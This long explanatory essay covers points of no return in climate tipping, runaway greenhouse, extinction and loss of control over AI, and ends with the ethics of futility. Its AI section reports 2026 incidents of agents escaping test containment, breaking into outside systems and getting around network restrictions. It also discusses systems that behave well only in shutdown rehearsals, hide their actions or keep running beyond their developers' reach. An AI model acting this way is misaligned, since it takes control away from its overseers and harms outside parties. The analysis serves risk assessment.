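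*The hysteresis of the Antarctic Ice Sheet* (Garbe, Albrecht and colleagues, 2020) found the same behaviour in a realistic model. At about 2°C of warming, West Antarctica was committed to an eventual partial collapse. It did not regrow to its present size until the world was at least 1°C colder than in pre-industrial times. Ice sheets respond slowly, so people can sometimes reverse the warming in time after crossing a threshold. *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) found that abrupt loss began between 1.7 and 2.3°C of warming in simulations. But even after a peak of 6°C, people could prevent much of the loss by bringing warming below 1.5°C within a few centuries. For Greenland, then, the point of no return may come long after warming passes the threshold.

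The melting ice sheet is an example of a self-reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. Such a feedback can make warming much worse without making it endless. Suppose every degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees, which cause *f* times as much again, and so on. If *f* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 0.5, feedback doubles the original warming, and then the warming stops. The warming continues without limit only if *f* reaches 1, at least until something else changes. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 1.2°C without feedbacks. Most estimates that include the faster feedbacks are between 2.5 and 4°C, which corresponds to an *f* of about 0.5 to 0.7.

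### The "hothouse trajectory"

Ripple, Wolf and colleagues argue in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that feedbacks and tipping elements together might push the climate past a point of no return. The planet would then be on a hothouse trajectory, committed to much higher temperatures in the long run even if people later cut their emissions. They distinguish this trajectory from the hothouse state it leads to, a far-future climate with extreme heat and seas many metres higher. People could be on the trajectory for a long time before they experienced that state.

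The paper, published in February 2026, lists 16 tipping elements, ten of which could add to global warming if they tipped. Tropical coral reefs have probably passed their estimated threshold of 1.2°C. The estimated threshold for the Greenland ice sheet ranges from 0.8 to 3.4°C, so the world may have passed it too or may still be far from it.

One element could also tip another. Meltwater from Greenland might weaken the Atlantic current that carries heat north, which could shift the tropical rains and dry out parts of the Amazon. The dying forest would release carbon and add to the warming. Ripple told Inside Climate News that processes such as ice-sheet collapse can continue even after the global temperature has stabilised.

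Ripple and colleagues made this argument in a peer-reviewed commentary that draws together earlier research and gives no probability that the world will enter a hothouse trajectory. They write that there is no precise scientific answer to whether people are now at risk of triggering one. They add that long-term warming per doubling of carbon dioxide might approach 8°C once slow changes in ice and vegetation are included. Even 8°C corresponds to an *f* of about 0.85, which would amplify warming severely but not make it endless.

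Swinda Falkena, a climate scientist at Utrecht University who did not work on the paper, told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that a hothouse trajectory is unlikely but plausible enough to deserve the world's concern. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "tipping point" oversimplifies very different processes and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. The list of 16 elements partly supports their argument, since it includes both coral reefs, which can die in a few hot summers, and ice sheets, which take centuries or millennia to melt.

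The philosophy paper *Points of No Return* (2009) argues that irreversible climate change makes the value of acting radically uncertain. That worry is strongest if there is only one threshold and people may already have passed it. If there are many thresholds at different temperatures, people who pass one still have good reason to avoid the next.

### Would a hothouse be uninhabitable?

Eos describes hothouse Earth as a world about 5°C warmer than in preindustrial times. That would be a disaster for farming and coastal cities, and possibly an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. It is much harder to see how it would kill everyone. About 50 million years ago, mammals, including early primates, lived on an Earth more than 10°C warmer than in the nineteenth century. However, they had far longer to adapt than people would, and they did not depend on harvests.

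The most direct danger is heat. People cool down by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, calculated that some regions would begin to exceed the limit of human survival at about 7°C of global warming. At 11 to 12°C, these regions would include the places where most people now live. Later laboratory tests suggest that even healthy young adults start to overheat in milder conditions than Sherwood and Huber assumed. Still, even at 12°C of warming, people could survive outdoors in the far north and south and on high ground.

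Warming on that scale is possible. Ripple and colleagues cite a median projection of 9.6°C by 2300 (range 6.6 to 14.1°C) for a scenario of very high fossil fuel use. The median is 3.3°C for a middle scenario, which may be closer to present policies and pledges.

In the worst case, the loss of low clouds could add to warming. *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, 2019) simulated the low clouds that shade large parts of the subtropical oceans. The clouds broke up when carbon dioxide passed 1,200 parts per million, about three times today's level, which added about 8°C of warming. They returned only after carbon dioxide had fallen well below that level. The simulation covered a small patch of cloud and represented the rest of the world very simply, so the threshold is uncertain.

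### The runaway greenhouse

A runaway greenhouse would end human life on Earth. Normally, a warmer planet sends more heat into space, which eventually stops the warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat. If the atmosphere becomes hot and wet enough, only its upper layers can radiate to space, and the heat they give off stops increasing as the surface warms. If the planet then absorbs more energy from sunlight than it can radiate, it keeps heating until the oceans have boiled away. Many scientists think this happened on Venus.

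Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, put the limit at 282 watts per square metre. The Earth now absorbs about 240, but they found that a steam-covered Earth would absorb 294, because steam absorbs sunlight that the planet now reflects. Such an Earth might therefore stay covered in steam under the present Sun, so present sunlight alone does not rule out a runaway.

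Goldblatt and his co-authors thought human emissions were probably insufficient to cause a runaway greenhouse. Ramirez, Kopparapu and colleagues (2014), in *Can increased atmospheric CO2 levels trigger a runaway greenhouse?*, interpreted the 2013 result to mean that a runaway would require about a hundred times today's carbon dioxide. Their own model, which left out changes in clouds, produced no runaway at any level of carbon dioxide.

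There isn't enough fuel to reach a hundredfold increase. The highest estimate given earlier for recoverable fossil fuels was 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. If people burned all of it and all the carbon stayed in the air, the carbon dioxide concentration would rise by about 1,400 parts per million, to a little over four times today's level. Adding the roughly 1.5 trillion tonnes of carbon in frozen northern soils would bring it to about six times today's level. On the best current assessment, people therefore almost certainly cannot cause a runaway greenhouse. The remaining doubt is mostly about how clouds behave in very hot, wet air. The Sun is slowly growing brighter and will probably cause a runaway in about a billion years.

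### Extinction through ecological collapse

People might also die out if the species they depend on disappeared. Strona and Bradshaw (2018), in *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change*, simulated many imaginary Earths as they warmed or cooled. Species that could tolerate the new temperature often died out anyway because they had lost their food. These knock-on extinctions made the loss of species up to ten times worse. Large, rapid climate changes accompanied the great mass extinctions.

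In *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct* (2021), the palaeontologist Henry Gee argues that our species may already owe an "extinction debt". Ecologists use this term when a species has lost too much habitat to survive in the long run but has not yet died out. Gee points to damaged habitats, low genetic variety and falling birth rates, and suspects that the human population will soon collapse. If he is right, humanity may have passed the point of no return while its population was still growing.

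Unlike most of the species in Strona and Bradshaw's simulations, humans can eat almost anything, live on every continent and move their crops to new places. Wheat, rice and maize supply roughly half of the calories people eat, and none of them needs insects for pollination. Aizen, Garibaldi and colleagues (2009), in *How much does agriculture depend on pollinators?*, estimated that losing all animal pollination would directly reduce farm output by 3 to 8 per cent. That would harm many people's health, but it would not leave the world without food. No one would suffocate if forests and plankton died, because the decay of all living things would use up less than 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air.

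Humanity also has some time. Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011), in *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, imagined that every threatened species died out within a century and that losses then continued at the same rate. Amphibians, mammals and birds would still take roughly 240 to 540 years to lose three quarters of their species, the usual threshold for a mass extinction. The species most useful to farmers would probably be among the last to die out, because people look after them.

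The more serious argument that climate change could cause extinction is indirect. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes of climate change, which could help cause wars and epidemics and leave societies too weak to recover from other disasters. But nobody has a model that can estimate how likely such a combination is. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and about the same from other environmental damage. These figures are his judgement, and they include outcomes in which people survive.

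A weakness in Gee's argument is that humans differ from the species described in the theory of extinction debt. The theory comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by Tilman, May and colleagues, in which the doomed species are strong competitors that are poor at spreading to new places. Humans are exceptionally good at spreading, and they can also restore the land they have damaged. Even other species with an extinction debt can still be saved. In *Extinction debt: a challenge for biodiversity conservation* (2009), Kuussaari, Bommarco and colleagues point out that as long as a threatened species survives, there is still time to restore its habitat.

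## Points of no return in the loss of control over AI

Unlike an ice sheet, an AI system that can plan ahead might react to people's plans to switch it off, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel describes loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, a loss of control could last only an afternoon, and people would pass a point of no return only if they could never regain control.

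### Unable or unwilling to switch it off

In *AI timelines and points of no return*, Gabriel Alfour proposes a "soft" point of no return and distinguishes it from a "hard" one. At the hard point, AI systems are capable enough to stop people from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, perhaps because the economy, the armed forces or their love lives depend on AI. Alfour thinks the soft point is about as final as the hard one and will probably come first.

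To measure how close the hard point is, people would have to test whether they can stop a system that resists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists what a shutdown requires: someone must notice the danger, find the machines responsible, have the authority to act and be able to isolate those machines, and essential services must have another way to keep running. A company can rehearse all of this, but success with today's system is weak evidence that people could stop a more capable one that behaves well only during rehearsals, so the first clear evidence that the hard point had passed might be a failed shutdown.

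One reader of Alfour's essay would put the point earlier, when even the people in charge can no longer discover that a system has the wrong goals, or can no longer act on the discovery. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, this happens when a dangerous system's overseers declare it innocent and nobody sees a reason to use the off switch, although it still works.

Alfour responded to the objection that political will can return by saying he meant a situation in which everything was so captive to AI that no independent will to govern was left. He thinks some chances have already gone. A single large country could once have made banning the development of superintelligence a priority, but he now finds it almost inconceivable that one would act alone and lead the others. A reader disagreed, suggesting that China's leader might decide to stop development, or that voters who had lost their jobs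 might elect a party that would. The reader's main doubt about relying on voters was that four years between elections may be too long.

Opinion polls can measure political will today, but not whether it could recover. Dependence on AI is easier to measure, because a hospital or power company could switch its AI systems off for a day and see what stopped working. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation may keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system, but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. Regular tests could reveal that problem while there is still time to train staff or build a backup.

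Another reader offered an early example of public attachment to AI. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then brought it back for paying customers because people liked it. This is weak evidence of a soft point of no return, since it shows only that one company gave in to its customers over one product.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever seized power. Like Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, its argument requires no single decisive event. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. Nobody has seen what they would do without that need.

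In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the buyers earn wages too. Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply:

1. Companies that keep employing people lose business to those that don't, so less money goes to workers.
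2. Workers have less to spend, so companies produce less for them and more for whoever has the money.
3. People expect AI to take over more jobs and stop training for them, which speeds up the change.
4. Governments that live on taxes from AI companies have less reason to listen to their citizens, whom they once needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
5. Companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

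AI could also change culture by removing a limit on very destructive ideologies, which have usually needed living followers and disappeared when the communities that held them failed. An ideology that AI systems could spread might outlast the people it ruined. In the extreme case, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

Statisticians already publish some of the figures that would reveal this process, such as labour's share of national income, but rising incomes, including wages, would not show that people were safe. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. Later it produces 1,000 units and people receive 100. They are two thirds richer, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 10%. In Kulveit and colleagues' simplified model, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can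 do everything.

Familiar economic incentives could explain the early steps, but the claim that the loss would be permanent has much less support. People who still had votes could tax AI companies or own them through a public fund, and use AI advisers to defend their interests. Norway has remained democratic while its government earns a great deal from oil, so a state with another source of income does not necessarily stop answering to its citizens. However, Norway still needs its citizens' work, so the comparison is only partial.

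Kulveit and colleagues reply in advance that economic pressure would weaken the political and cultural forces that might resist it. They also think that, as of 2025, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. But someone may still find one. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating decisions to AI is not in itself disempowerment, because people may still be able to take them back. The share of decisions that AI makes is therefore a poor measure of disempowerment. A better measure is how often people try to overrule or replace AI systems, and whether they succeed.

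### Governments that no longer need cooperation

AI might also make political lock-in possible, as in Greaves's example of a dictatorship that nobody can remove. Kulveit and colleagues explain that earlier regimes were less secure because even an autocrat needed people to work, collect taxes and fight, and a regime that failed to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapsed. The governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were machines would not face the same pressure.

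A regime could last much longer if it relied on fewer commanders. Suppose, as an invented example, that a regime falls if any one of its ten commanders turns against it, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. On average, it would last between five and six years with ten commanders and 50 years with only one. If machines replaced the last commander, this danger would disappear.

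A regime that replaced its soldiers with machines could still fall if the ruler's heirs quarreled, the machines failed, or a foreign power intervened. To hold power permanently, it would have to survive all of these dangers, and no regime has yet had the technology to try. Outsiders could see the replacement happening, which would give some warning, but they would find it much harder to learn who controlled the machines.

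### When a halt can no longer be enforced

Governments have agreed to limit nuclear and biological weapons, and they could agree to stop the training of more capable AI. Inspectors could check such an agreement today because training the most advanced systems takes large data centres full of specialised chips. The production of those chips is much harder to hide than what a particular data centre is doing.

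But researchers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing power. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the amount needed falls by about two-thirds every year. As an invented example, suppose that training a dangerous system would take 100,000 chips today, and that inspectors can find any site with more than 1,000. The table shows how many chips would be needed in later years at that pace and at a slower one.

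| Years from now | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 140 | 8,800 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,700 |
| 12 | Less than 1 | 770 |

Inspectors lose the ability to enforce the halt after about 4.2 years at the faster pace and about 11.4 years at the slower one. Better inspection helps less than a slower pace, since being able to find sites with only 100 chips would add about two years at the faster pace. An agreement that also restricted research into more efficient training would therefore last much longer than one that only counted chips, though research is harder to monitor.

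A halt can be useful even if it cannot last. Epoch AI has also estimated that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Taking 4.5 as the figure and including better methods, effective computing power grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 a year. If dangerous AI is five years away at that pace, and governments freeze computing power at today's level, the wait becomes

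5 × ln(13.5) / ln(3) ≈ 12 years

The freeze would gain about seven years. It might gain more, because researchers need large computers to test new methods.

Nobody could date this point of no return from public records, because companies keep many of their methods secret. The date also depends on what makes a system dangerous. If the danger comes from millions of copies working at once, running them would still require large data centres, which inspectors could look for. Even after a halt became unenforceable, humanity could still survive if people had by then learned to build such systems safely or defend themselves against them.

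For now, the obstacle to a general halt is political. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He fears that authoritarian states would develop the technology first, and believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the objection about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China did not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included everybody. If Amodei would, the task is to reach an agreement, which is difficult but not a point of no return.

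### What would count as permanent

Like Ord, Sienicki and Sienicki count extinction and collapse without recovery as existential. Their third outcome is disempowerment that people have no realistic means of reversing. They insist that evidence of severe disruption is not evidence of any of these. Suppose an AI-assisted attack cut off electricity across a continent. To show that the loss was permanent, someone would have to explain why the survivors could never restore electricity or govern themselves without it. Showing that they had failed to do so by a certain date would not be enough.

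Their framework separates the risk into two parts. Let *C* be a worldwide catastrophe caused with the help of AI, let *Q* be the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if it happens, and let *E* be any of those outcomes. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

For example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and people have a 95 per cent chance of recovering from it. The chance of a catastrophe without recovery is then 0.5 per cent. If gradual disempowerment has a further 2 per cent chance of becoming permanent without a catastrophe, the total chance of passing a point of no return is 2.5 per cent. Someone who prepared only for sudden disasters would miss most of that risk.

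The formula also shows how the chance of recovering from a catastrophe can fall even when safety improves. Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 1 per cent chance of a permanent one, and better safeguards reduce these to 3 and 0.5 per cent. If a catastrophe happens, the chance of recovering from it falls from 90 to about 86 per cent, but the risk of a permanent one has halved.

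Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that no benchmark, a standard test of what an AI system can do, establishes that an existential threshold has been crossed. That seems right, because a benchmark measures the system, while whether a loss of control is permanent also depends on what people can still do about it. For example, people could still keep a system safely isolated even if it scored very high in hacking.

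These criteria work well for judging whether humanity has already lost, but they are too strict for deciding whether to take precautions, because anyone who waited for proof that recovery was impossible would act too late.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI said this was an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test. Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had broken into outside systems. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) describes the Anthropic incident among cases of AI acting beyond its assigned task.

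OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, TechSpot reported. It also kept a significant number of other jobs paused until it could move them to safer environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September, a model in training got around a network restriction and gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a control system that it says can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

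People could therefore still stop these systems, and the hard point had not passed for them. But the 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. In July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If he is right, a shutdown system that runs on a company's own machines might fail when it is most needed. A more capable AI system might also hide its actions for longer, or keep running on machines that its developer does not control. The incidents make these possibilities more credible, since present agents sometimes exceed their authority in ways their developers did not intend, but they do not show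 that a future system would become impossible to stop.

There are signs that control is becoming harder. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that some unreleased models surpass every released one in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control in internal tests. Some of these models may never be released, but that would not remove the risk, since all the incidents described here began inside companies.

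The pauses are also evidence about the soft point, because they show that developers were willing to delay valuable work, in Anthropic's case without an incident to force them. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

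Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had also released new models earlier that month. Tech Trenches concedes that there was probably some delay, since Anthropic had mentioned one in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. OpenAI likewise postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

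These short, partial, voluntary pauses show that some developers will give up some speed for safety. No event of 2026 tested whether a government could make every developer stop for years against the wishes of investors and customers.

### How much time the forecasters give

Some prominent researchers warn that humanity could soon lose control of AI. In September 2026, Amodei warned that unless companies spent more time on safeguards, large numbers of AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet within six to twelve months, according to Veiga. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave European leaders a similar warning about the next three years, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. The same article reports that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, sees a high risk of losing control within three years and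 a real risk within six to twelve months.

These judgements are not independent. Hinton had expected such dangers in about ten years, but began to consider an earlier date after he learned of Christiano's forecast. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their estimates separately.

Others expect slower progress, at least towards particular abilities. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. He means roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones. Simply extrapolating the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete suggests that they will take about five years to reach an 80% success rate on year-long projects. Progress in many other kinds of work has been slower than in software.

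None of these dates is a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, which could come years before a takeover or before AI gains any of these abilities. A slower forecast therefore does not prove that people have plenty of time. The short deadlines also do not imply that effort is futile, because Amodei's warning applies only if companies neglect safeguards, and Hinton's only if people fail to act at once. If both dates pass without disaster, it may be hard to tell whether the forecasts were wrong or the safeguards worked.

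## When further effort would be futile

Some people take a grim forecast about AI or the climate as a reason to give up. Whether that is a good reason depends on how much their effort would change the chance of survival.

### How much difference effort makes

Suppose the chance of survival is *p*₀ if a group does nothing and *p*₁ if it tries. If survival is worth *V* and trying costs *C*, the group should try when

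(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *C*

The value of further effort depends only on how much it raises the chance of survival. Raising the chance from 1 to 2 per cent saves 80 million of the world's eight billion people on average, and so does raising it from 50 to 51 per cent. If the chance is 95 per cent with or without the effort, the effort is futile even though the odds are good. A mission to push the asteroid 2024 YR4 away from the Moon would have been futile because the asteroid was always going to miss.

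When the odds of survival are low, effort may achieve less, because low odds often mean that several things have to go right. Suppose survival requires solving two problems, and a group can raise the chance of solving one of them from 10 to 20 per cent. This raises the chance of survival from 9 to 18 per cent if the other problem has a 90 per cent chance of being solved, but only from 1 to 2 per cent if it has a 10 per cent chance. A pessimist may therefore be right to expect less from the same work, but still has to estimate how much difference it would make.

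### A hundred failures in a row

Doctors have argued for decades about when to call a treatment futile. In 1990 Lawrence Schneiderman, Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen proposed calling a treatment futile if it has failed in all of the last 100 cases. They also proposed this for treatment that merely keeps a permanently unconscious patient alive or cannot end a patient's dependence on intensive care.

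A hundred failures do not prove that a treatment never works. If it works with probability *p*, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the treatment worked more than 3 per cent of the time, 100 attempts would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of producing a success. But a treatment that saves one patient in a hundred would still fail in all 100 attempts about 37 per cent of the time.

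| Failures in a row, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out at the 95 per cent level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

John Lantos and his colleagues objected that nobody can define futility precisely, because doctors interpret the same statistics differently and people disagree about what a treatment is for. A patient may think a 2 per cent chance of recovery is worth having. The next patient may also differ from the previous hundred in some way that matters. And once doctors stop giving a treatment, they see no more cases that could prove them wrong.

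The Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie* describes a dispute over the purpose of medical treatment. By late 1990, doctors at a Minnesota hospital had confirmed that Wanglie was permanently unconscious and would always depend on a respirator. They considered further treatment futile, but her family wanted it to continue and hoped for a miracle. The respirator was keeping her alive. Her husband thought that was reason enough to use it, and more data about respirators could not have settled whether he was right.

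Calling a treatment futile can also change who makes the decision. Jecker and Schneiderman argued that doctors should discuss withholding futile treatment with patients but do not need their permission. Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association, called disputes over futile treatment a great reversal in medical ethics. In the 1970s families had fought to have treatment stopped, but by the 1990s some were demanding treatment that the staff thought useless.

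### When to stop protecting a tiger

Conservationists sometimes don't know whether the species they are protecting still exists. In 2008 Iadine Chadès and her colleagues studied this problem using the Sumatran tiger as an example. In their model, as *Partial observability and management of ecological systems* summarises it, the tiger is either extant or extinct, and each year the manager can protect its habitat, survey for tigers or do nothing. Protection makes extinction less likely, a survey may reveal a living tiger, and doing nothing saves money for other species.

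The manager never knows the true state for certain, so the model tracks a belief *b*, the probability that the tiger survives. An invented example shows how *b* changes. Suppose it starts at 90 per cent and that a survey finds the tiger 40 per cent of the time if it is there. After a survey that finds nothing, the new belief is

0.6*b* / (0.6*b* + 1 − *b*)

The probability that tigers are still present is 84 per cent after one unsuccessful survey, 41 per cent after five and 5 per cent after ten, if we ignore the chance that the last tigers die between surveys.

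Now suppose protection costs 1 unit and would raise the tiger's chance of survival by five percentage points if any tigers are left. If saving the species is worth 100 units, protection is worthwhile as long as *b* × 0.05 × 100 is more than 1, so *b* must be above 20 per cent. The manager would stop after eight unsuccessful surveys. If the species were worth 1,000 units, the limit would be 2 per cent, and the manager would stop after twelve.

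Chadès and her colleagues found a similar pattern in the full model. Managers should protect a valuable species for some time even if they are unsure that it still exists. If nobody sees it, they should eventually switch from protecting it to surveying for it, and give up only if the surveys also find nothing. When they should stop depends on the species' value and the cost of protection, as well as on the evidence.

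Nicol and Chadès (2012) point out in *Which States Matter?* that money spent on monitoring cannot be spent on protection, though monitoring can prevent mistakes. Delay may be worthwhile when a decision is irreversible. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* models when to take every remaining member of a species into captivity, and its method allows managers to postpone that step while they learn more. But they can also wait too long, and conservationists have often failed to act in time even when they had the money.

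### The dispute over triage

Triage originally meant sorting wounded soldiers so that doctors could first treat those whom treatment would help most. Some conservationists want to choose between species in the same way. Suppose a budget could either raise one nearly hopeless species' chance of survival by five percentage points or raise the chances of five others by 20 points each. The second choice would save one species on average, compared with a twentieth of a species for the first.

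Opponents of triage reply that the budget is not fixed, since a famous animal on the brink of extinction may attract money that nobody would give to the other five. They also fear that governments will use triage as an excuse to let species die out. And experts can be wrong about which cases are hopeless. When biologists caught the last wild California condor in 1987, only 27 birds remained, all in captivity. There are now more than 500. Genetic evidence also did not support the claim that inbreeding had already doomed the vaquita.

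These objections show that triage is risky, but managers with too little money still have to choose among species. Refusing to rank species openly would not increase their budgets, and they might neglect some species without considering how they could have helped.

### One patient and no earlier cases

The test proposed in 1990 cannot show that saving humanity is futile, because there are no earlier cases to count. With zero failures, its formula is consistent with any probability of success, including zero, so the result is no reason for optimism.

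Triage does not carry over well to human extinction either. A conservationist who gives up on one species can save another, whose survival does not depend on the first, but humanity has to survive every danger it faces. If an engineered disease were certain to kill everyone next year, protecting people from an asteroid due in ten years would be pointless. Giving up on one danger is therefore sensible only if people have a reasonable chance of surviving it without further work. People can still prioritize the danger where their effort would most improve the overall chance of survival.

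The tiger model applies better to humanity, because managers using it weigh their doubt about whether a case is hopeless against the stakes. It also suggests that people who think they may have passed a point of no return should put some resources into finding out. But a manager who stops protecting the tiger may later see one and start again, whereas a humanity that wrongly gave up might die out before anyone discovered the mistake.

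### If someone is 99 per cent sure

Consider someone who is 99 per cent sure that all is lost. If she is wrong, she thinks a certain effort would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points. She should then expect it to add

0.01 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points

The effort has one chance in 2,000 of making the difference between everyone dying and humanity surviving. With eight billion people alive, it would save about four million lives on average. This does not mean that four million particular people will live.

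Greater certainty would reduce the value of trying. The table assumes that the effort costs 100 billion dollars.

| How sure she is that all is lost | Expected addition to the chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.05 points | 4 million | $25,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.0005 points | 40,000 | $2.5 million |
| 99.9999% | 0.000005 points | 400 | $250 million |

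American government agencies are willing to spend more than 10 million dollars to prevent one death. By that standard, the effort is an excellent use of money in the first row and a good one in the second. In the last row it is too expensive, at least if we count only people now alive.

She would need extremely strong evidence to be 99.9999 per cent sure. A model may put humanity's chance at one in a billion, but if there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong, nearly all the remaining hope comes from that 1 per cent. If she has misunderstood the danger, her plan may also not help as she expects, and could even make things worse. So the five points must be her estimate of the plan's average effect in the cases where there is still hope, including those where it does harm.

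### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Calculations like this can justify almost anything if the stakes are large enough. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise a reward so large that the calculation favors handing over the wallet. Most people conclude that they should keep it, and that such tiny chances should not decide what they do.

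The same problem arises when someone counts all future people. Bostrom estimated in 2013 that the Earth alone could support at least 10^16 future lives. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives on average. A plan with almost no chance of working could then seem more important than a hospital.

If everyone ignores chances below some limit, such as one in a million, a group can miss a large benefit. Suppose that 10,000 people could each raise humanity's chance of survival by one in ten million. Each would do nothing, although together they could have raised it by a tenth of a percentage point, which would save eight million lives in expectation. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply to their combined effect, and it isn't obvious which people to include.

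Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every solution to the problem has a consequence that is hard to accept. If you are certain to get something good, it seems worth reducing your chance of winning by 1 per cent in return for a far larger prize. It seems worth making the next exchange too, which cuts your remaining chance by 1 per cent for a prize that is far larger again. After 1,000 exchanges, you have about one chance in 23,000 of winning something enormous. To avoid ending up there, you must either refuse, at some point, a slightly smaller chance of a vastly better prize, or accept that each option can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

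Nobody has solved this problem, but it matters less for the woman who is 99 per cent sure that all is lost. Her effort has one chance in 2,000 of succeeding, and people wear seat belts to protect themselves against smaller yearly risks. Her calculation also doesn't depend on there being trillions of future people. The problem is much more serious for someone who has no idea how a plan could work and gives it a tiny probability of success only because nobody can prove that the probability is zero. That person could just as easily make up an equal probability that the plan does harm.

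### Bendell's "Deep Adaptation"

Some people who consider a disaster practically certain have advised others on how to respond. In *Deep Adaptation* (2018), Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, told readers to expect an "inevitable near-term societal collapse due to climate change". He published the paper through his own institute after a journal's reviewers asked for major changes, and more than 600,000 people had downloaded it by 2019.

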